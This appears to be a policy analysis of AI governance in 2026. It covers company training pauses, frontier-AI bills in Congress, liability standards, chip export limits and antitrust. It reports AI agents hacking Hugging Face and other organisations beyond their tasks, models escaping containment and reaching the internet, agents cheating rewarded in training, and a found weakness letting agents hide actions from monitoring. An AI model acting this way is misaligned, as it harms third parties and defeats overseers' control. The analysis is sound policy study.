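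Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, although its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack did little damage, but it is close to the kind of near miss for which Weil would award punitive damages, since a more capable group of agents could have done far more harm.

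### Other companies' tests, and the British institute's

On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems.

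Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a configuration mistake let it reach the internet during a test by an outside company, Irregular. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries. After a wider review of its own agents, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

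The AI Security Institute also recorded unrequested attacks when it tested a version of OpenAI's Astra before release, according to The Next Web. The test took place in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said other incidents involving the institute and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

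The simulation showed the same tendency without putting any real system at risk. But the institute reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The table lists six occasions when the two companies stopped or withheld work. Several concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

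| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Length | Who decided on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra, August | Capability: OpenAI could not rule out its Critical level for cyberattacks | Parts of Astra's development and release | Release began on 3 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, August | Incident: the Hugging Face break-in, alongside concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
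| Anthropic, August | Followed the three breaches | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Incident: a model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Alignment: the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | OpenAI |
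| Anthropic, November | None; a precaution | First stage of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Anthropic |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety work after the July break-in. The company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

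The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, a model that should have had no internet access got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI gave this as its reason for halting training in September in its incident report, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which also reported that the company's kill switch had failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the halt to agents that had probed government websites.

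That halt ended on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these flaws and tightened its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains its most advanced models in an "offline world" of stored web pages, as AWP's *Nach Hacks* describes.

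OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

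Anthropic's November delay was different because no test result or incident prompted it. The company used the time to move dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. It continued smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the delay, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut.

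### Whether the pauses worked as their designers planned

Events in 2026 showed that companies will sometimes stop voluntarily, which critics of the scaling policies had doubted in 2023. OpenAI said the September halt came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Under the scaling policies, companies were to stop when a model reached a capability threshold, but only the delay to Astra began that way. An alignment test led GPT-6.1's developer to shelve the model, after the company's own researchers had raised concerns. That decision is also a counterexample to Leicht's fear that companies will get used to releasing models after alarming results. It does not contradict Alfour's claim, which was about stops caused by outside testers.

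None of the stops in the table required a rival to do anything, and none worked like the scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett. Under that scheme, a developer would pause whenever its model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work too. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's halt, according to Reuters, though OpenAI had not yet announced the halt. In November, ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite their public calls for a slowdown.

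Aguirre's 2023 warning that a company under competitive pressure would soon decide it had solved the problem is harder to assess. OpenAI's halt lasted only 11 days, but the company found and fixed real flaws during it. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the fixes were good enough. After the July break-in, METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, including whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, possibly longer than the September halt. If a company had to wait for such an investigation before restarting, halting would be more disruptive, and the company would have more reason to avoid it.

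### Calls to slow down before the next alarm

*Pacing the Frontier*, a public call in July for slower AI development, did not make the slowdown conditional on any one test result. Dario Amodei adopted its phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

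He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because competition law is an obstacle to such agreements. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step, and Altman endorsed the call.

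Amodei said this was not a halt, and that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so he thought researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. His argument gives a slowdown a purpose that the six-month pause lacked, but it also means slowing down only when models can already do serious harm and companies earn the most from continuing.

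In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on the idea. He wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. The wait would apply whether or not a test had found the model dangerous, so it is close to a structural measure, although someone would have to decide what counts as "much more capable". For training and release, he prefers capability thresholds set by a qualified government agency to compute caps. He gave no figures for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would also leave companies open to lawsuits and let states pass stricter rules.

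Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one he recommends. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to investors and competition. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by staying ahead, and that the safety standard it sets for them does not justify this if it is "still woefully inadequate".

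OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to make a weapon, and a developer can calculate it without giving an agent access to a computer network. But it would miss much of what a model gains from tools or longer reasoning, so OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. The company also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

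### Did testing reveal the danger or cause it?

People who favour testing can point out that the summer's tests exposed a danger while it was still small. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and feared that there might not be another warning. Researchers obtained thousands of messages from the incident in which agents discussed their plans. The incident also led to stricter controls, the August halt and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Bills in Congress also cited the incidents.

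Critics can answer that Hugging Face would not have been attacked in July if OpenAI had not been running the test. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards and given agents hundreds of tasks that none of its models had ever solved. ExploitGym measured how well the agents could hack, not whether they would stay within bounds, so no score on it would have given OpenAI a reason to stop. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI found its own agents through an ordinary security alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs.

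Testing stopped nothing in advance, as its critics say, but cancelling the test would not have removed the problem. The agents had started leaving messages and reaching the internet in May, during training. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to cheat had become more common and that the training had rewarded them. Agents running on Sol, whose cheating METR had reported in June, also played a smaller part in the July attack. Tests had therefore detected a relevant tendency in one of the models involved, but OpenAI had no rule that heavy cheating on one test would stop the next test.

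Requiring a licence to train a model could have helped, because an inspector can check how a company isolates its agents before the model exists. The inspector might still have approved OpenAI's arrangements, since the agents used previously unknown flaws. To decide how secure a test environment must be, a regulator needs to know how well the model can hack, and measuring that safely requires an environment the model can't escape. Developers could start with weaker models and simulated networks, as the AI Security Institute did, and strengthen the isolation before testing each more capable model. The main benefit of slower development would be more time for this work.

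## Congress, September 2025 to December 2026

Several members of Congress proposed both testing and structural measures. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, co-sponsored consecutively numbered bills on testing and liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on an auditing bill and a liability bill in 2026. By early December 2026, none of these had become law. The measures closest to passing limited chip sales to China and did not depend on any model's test results.

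### Tests without a pass mark

On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences together in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a model unless they took part, but a poor test result would not block its release.

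The programme would last seven years, but within 360 days the department would have to use the results to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor computing hardware. It would also have to prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. This is close to the defenders' view that testing helps prepare for stronger rules. Critics could object to the bill's stated purpose of ensuring that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing", because opponents of a compute cap could ask Congress to wait for the data.

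In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* page showed no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft AI law in June 2026 and later split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

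The strictest duties would apply to developers that had taken in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's protections were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The developer would have 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the auditor would then have a week to judge the answer. The bill itself would not force the developer to adopt the recommendations.

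Protections would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If an auditor expected a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 percent, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would pass. At 4 percent, the expected loss would be $400 billion and the model would fail. This standard would allow more risk as a model became more useful, whereas Campos's 2023 proposal, which also relied on such probabilities, called for a fixed limit on risk.

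The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, before completing a technical assessment. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, so the two orders together could suspend a model for about four and a half months. The Secretary could then renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding.

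The government would therefore have the burden of proof. The word "imminent" also limits the power, because a court might not apply that word to the internet takeover that Amodei feared within 6 to 12 months.

The reporting rules might have helped sooner. They would require a developer to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. If the signs an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May had counted as a loss of control, the company would have had to notify the government roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

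Regulators could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

### Anthropic's version

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. The bill would also require tests, outside evaluators and incident reports, and set the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

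Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and courts generally could not review it until the Secretary issued a final order. Anthropic's draft would better protect companies against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could delay action in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

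Anthropic had a particular reason to want limits on officials' power, since the same article reported that the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, under which even the President could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure. Either bill would replace some of the White House's informal pressure with a power with published criteria, though companies might still choose to comply with informal requests.

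### What a victim would have to prove

The liability bills differ in how much fault they require. The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reported that individuals and attorneys general could sue over bad design, missing warnings, broken warranties, or products that were defective or unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is a form of strict liability, under which a victim usually has to prove the defect but not the maker's carelessness. Claims about warnings are often closer to negligence, because they depend on what the maker should have known.

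Durbin and Hawley presented the bill mainly as protection for children who use chatbots. It is less clear how it would apply to catastrophes. If a model correctly explains to a criminal how to attack a power station, a court would have to decide whether the model is defective or working as designed.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a discussion draft of March 2026, would let victims sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that a victim would not have to show that a reasonable alternative existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This would partly address Weil's complaint that victims must name a precaution the developer should have taken. The draft also includes an Energy Department testing programme.

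Hawley returned to liability after the break-ins of 2026. On 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal law against hacking to AI agents. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable, in civil and criminal cases, if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew or "had reason to know" that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk. The developers' standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness, although in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* Hawley had described his plan as covering companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion".

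A capability evaluation could prove that a developer knew what its model could do. OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, since it was testing their ability to hack when they attacked Hugging Face. This could discourage developers from testing, but the words "reason to know" reduce the advantage of staying ignorant, because a developer whose rivals' similar models could all hack would have reason to suspect that its own could too.

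A company may also try to shift its liability by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under Blackburn's draft, clauses that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as creating a right to sue over hacking by AI agents, but does not say whether victims would have to prove negligence or recklessness, or could win without proving fault.

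### Pausing first and testing afterwards

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would limit AI development first and require federal review of models later. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a halt to data-centre construction in S. 4214, introduced it with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. Sanders and Casar said the bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

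Under this plan, companies would have to wait for the government to learn how to test models, so they would have a strong reason to help it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, they could keep releasing models while it learned. When the pause ended would depend heavily on who ran the agency. An administration that disliked the pause could write weak rules quickly, while one that favoured it could take years to set up the reviews.

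Sanders and Casar's bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and subject companies to what they call a "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would base shutdown orders on incidents instead of test results. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down even if no incident had occurred. These switches would still need testing, since OpenAI's own switch reportedly failed in September.

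### Chip limits moved fastest

In December three bills to restrict China's access to chips were close to passing. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors, and the Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing Chinese chip-making equipment, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

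On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add the bills to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed one every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

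A large Nvidia customer faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China.

These limits are structural measures, but they would not stop an American company from training a larger model. The location tracking might still help regulators enforce a future compute cap. The main disadvantage of the limits is that they could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its chips. That would weaken any cap that depended on American suppliers.

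The table gives each proposal's latest known status.

| Proposal | What sets off a restriction or payment | Standard of liability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Refusal to take part in testing | None | No action after referral, as of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | None | In committee; Trahan revising it, 1 December 2026 |
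| Anthropic's draft | Court order over an imminent risk | None | Early private draft, November 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Harm from an AI product | Strict for defects, with other product claims | Introduced September 2025; still a proposal in February 2026 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Harm from an AI system | Negligence, strict liability and warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent | Recklessness for operators; close to negligence for developers | Announced 1 October 2026 |
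| CLAIM Act | Harm from an agent | Not given in Crowell & Moring's summary | Draft released 7 October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law itself, then a model review | None; criminal penalties | Introduced September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A catastrophic incident | None | Planned, November 2026 |
| Three chip bills | An attempt to supply China | None | Cleared for the defence bill 3 December 2026; not yet passed |

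### Which state laws would survive

The June 2026 draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two software and technology trade associations supported the draft, according to Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

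The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office said the bill would replace with federal rules.

The clause also covers state requirements that a developer obtain outside approval before training or releasing a model, which would probably rule out state licensing. It doesn't list liability, so a state could apparently still pass a strict liability law like the one Weil helped to design in Rhode Island. The bill doesn't protect developers from lawsuits, but it does protect the licensed auditors, whom victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model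 could lose its licence but wouldn't owe the victims damages.

Lau and colleagues report that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic's October draft would also override some state laws, but Amodei's outline of 30 November would let states pass stricter laws.

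### The White House and the November elections

Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

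Hawley and Murphy announced their bill two days after the accord, and Trahan released hers the following week. An accord like this could let lawmakers say that the problem was already being addressed, but it did not stop these two bills. The dates show no more than that, because both bills were probably in preparation before the accord.

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a House seat. Crowell & Moring report that 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Hendrix reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year, 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the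 government had done too little to regulate AI.

The ballot measures show support for one kind of restriction, at least locally. Neither poll result shows whether voters would choose audits, liability or a moratorium.

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats voting together would still need at least four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

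### Sponsors who want both

Trahan's two bills, Hawley's two bills of September 2025 and Blackburn's combined draft are all evidence against the strongest form of the crowding-out claim. Trahan did not treat audits as a reason to exempt developers from lawsuits, and her auditing bill is compatible with her liability bill. Opponents of safety rules also seem to rely more on other arguments. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said the objection he hears is competition with China.

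But sponsors of AI safety bills are the least likely to think that testing is enough. The claim is mainly about undecided lawmakers and which bill Congress takes up first. By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had a full text and 11 co-sponsors from both parties, while the CLAIM Act had been public as a draft for only about six weeks. Liccardo also said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits, so Congress could move quickly on them. If Congress passes only those measures and then turns to other subjects, testing will have displaced liability, even though some of its sponsors wanted both.

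## Antitrust and market structure as safety tools

Antitrust law is based on the idea that competition benefits the public. Some AI safety researchers argue that competition between AI developers makes a catastrophe more likely, because a developer that takes extra care may fall behind its rivals. If they are right, a government that breaks up a large AI company could increase that risk. Opponents of monopoly think concentrated market power is more dangerous than competition.

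### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) turned the first argument into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

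In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its enmity. At enmity 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster also rises by one percentage point, so it loses 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its level, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

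With five teams, each would win only one time in five, so it loses only 0.002 from the same cut in safety. The teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster reaches 80 percent. If a court split one of two equal companies into two equally capable ones, the race would have three teams and the risk would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

The table applies the formulas to other cases, with the same maximum capability.

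| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. The race is never safer when teams do have this knowledge. If everyone's capability is public, for example, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Published test scores could have this effect, because developers can use them to see how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also has a drawback, which is that it makes trust harder to build.

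Having more teams can occasionally be safer. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. But adding teams lowers the risk only when skill matters far more than cutting corners, and the risk is already low in those cases.

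In the model, a team with no rivals always chooses complete safety. This result assumes that the team knows how to make its AI safe and that only rivalry would make it careless. A real monopolist might be overconfident or want to save money. The model also leaves out courts, customers and regulators. It gives good reason to expect that rivalry makes developers hurry, but its percentages are not forecasts.

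### The safety case against concentration

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the industry as a stack of layers, including chips, cloud computing and models, and finds concentration within and across several of them. One traditional antimonopoly remedy is structural separation, which bars a company that controls one layer from owning a business in another. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains Gemini, so a strict rule would split these businesses into three companies.

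Separating cloud companies from AI developers could remove a conflict of interest without requiring anyone to test a model. Many plans for controlling computing power rely on cloud companies to report suspicious customers or cut them off, but the largest cloud companies have invested in the leading developers and would damage their own investments by cutting those developers off. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 percent and says that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in one quarter.

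A second argument is about political power. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $5 billion, five companies spend $25 billion to build five similar models, when one company could serve the same customers with a single $5 billion model. Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* concludes that the market for the most advanced models tends strongly towards concentration. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* discusses their research and warns that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to shape regulation to their own benefit. Korinek and Vipra's later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, considers how a concentrated market could lead to an "unprecedented accumulation of power".

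If corporate power defeats safety laws, limiting it would help every other measure, and governments could block mergers or break up companies without testing any model. But small companies and their investors lobby too. Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 partly on behalf of start-ups, so a less concentrated industry might oppose regulation just as effectively.

A third argument is that a company can become too important to stop. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, applied the phrase "too big to fail" to the AI industry. If most hospitals and banks relied on one company's model, suspending it would cause serious harm, so a regulator might hesitate even if the model was dangerous. A single flaw or attack could also affect all of them at once. A regulator could limit a company's size without testing its models, but would still need a reason, such as a test result or an accident,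 to suspend a particular model.

Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to keep the market open to new entrants and to stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them. They also want regulators to hold the most capable models to quality standards, including safety standards, because a dominant company would face less pressure from competition. Regulators would need to test models to enforce those standards.

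The tendency to monopoly may also be weaker than it looked in 2023. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded the performance of large American companies with a fraction of their resources. If small companies can catch up this way, governments have less reason to worry about monopoly and more to worry about a race among many developers.

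Structural separation partly avoids the objection from the race model, because moving Gemini into a separate company wouldn't change the number of companies building advanced models. But if separation gave start-ups fairer access to chips and cloud computing, more of them might join the race. Separation could also increase enmity. Google has invested in Anthropic, so it profits if Anthropic succeeds, and a rule that made Google sell its stake would remove that reason to accept second place.

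American courts have recently been reluctant to break up technology companies. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising technology markets. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange, but on 2 September 2026 the judge instead imposed rules on its conduct, with six years of monitoring, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The court in a separate case about Google's search engine had also chosen conduct rules. A company's size alone doesn't break American antitrust law, so the government would have to prove that an AI company had acted illegally before a court could break it up. Congress could order separation without that proof, but it would have to pass a new law.

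### The request for an exemption

In 2026 some AI companies wanted to compete less. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In June, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. In a September essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

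An antitrust waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement to delay a model. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said in September that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

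Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". In his personal opinion, the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

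The Justice Department, which shares antitrust enforcement with the FTC, was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any leading developer with a concern could get a meeting, but none had asked. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that his department was considering whether to update its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to cover AI threats. Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for a special exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who had held Woodward's job, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already covered dangerous products.

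Hawley, who was preparing his bill on liability for AI agents, told the companies "no, no, no" on 30 September, according to MeriTalk. He objected to the exemption, to any role for the companies in writing the rules, and to further collusion. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that companies should not call their products uncontrollable while avoiding responsibility for the damage.

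Ferguson and Hawley had good reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown would also spare the leading companies some of the cost of competing. But the public may need a slowdown even if those companies profit from it. Whether it does depends on how dangerous the next models are and what developers would do with the extra time, and neither man answered those questions in his objection.

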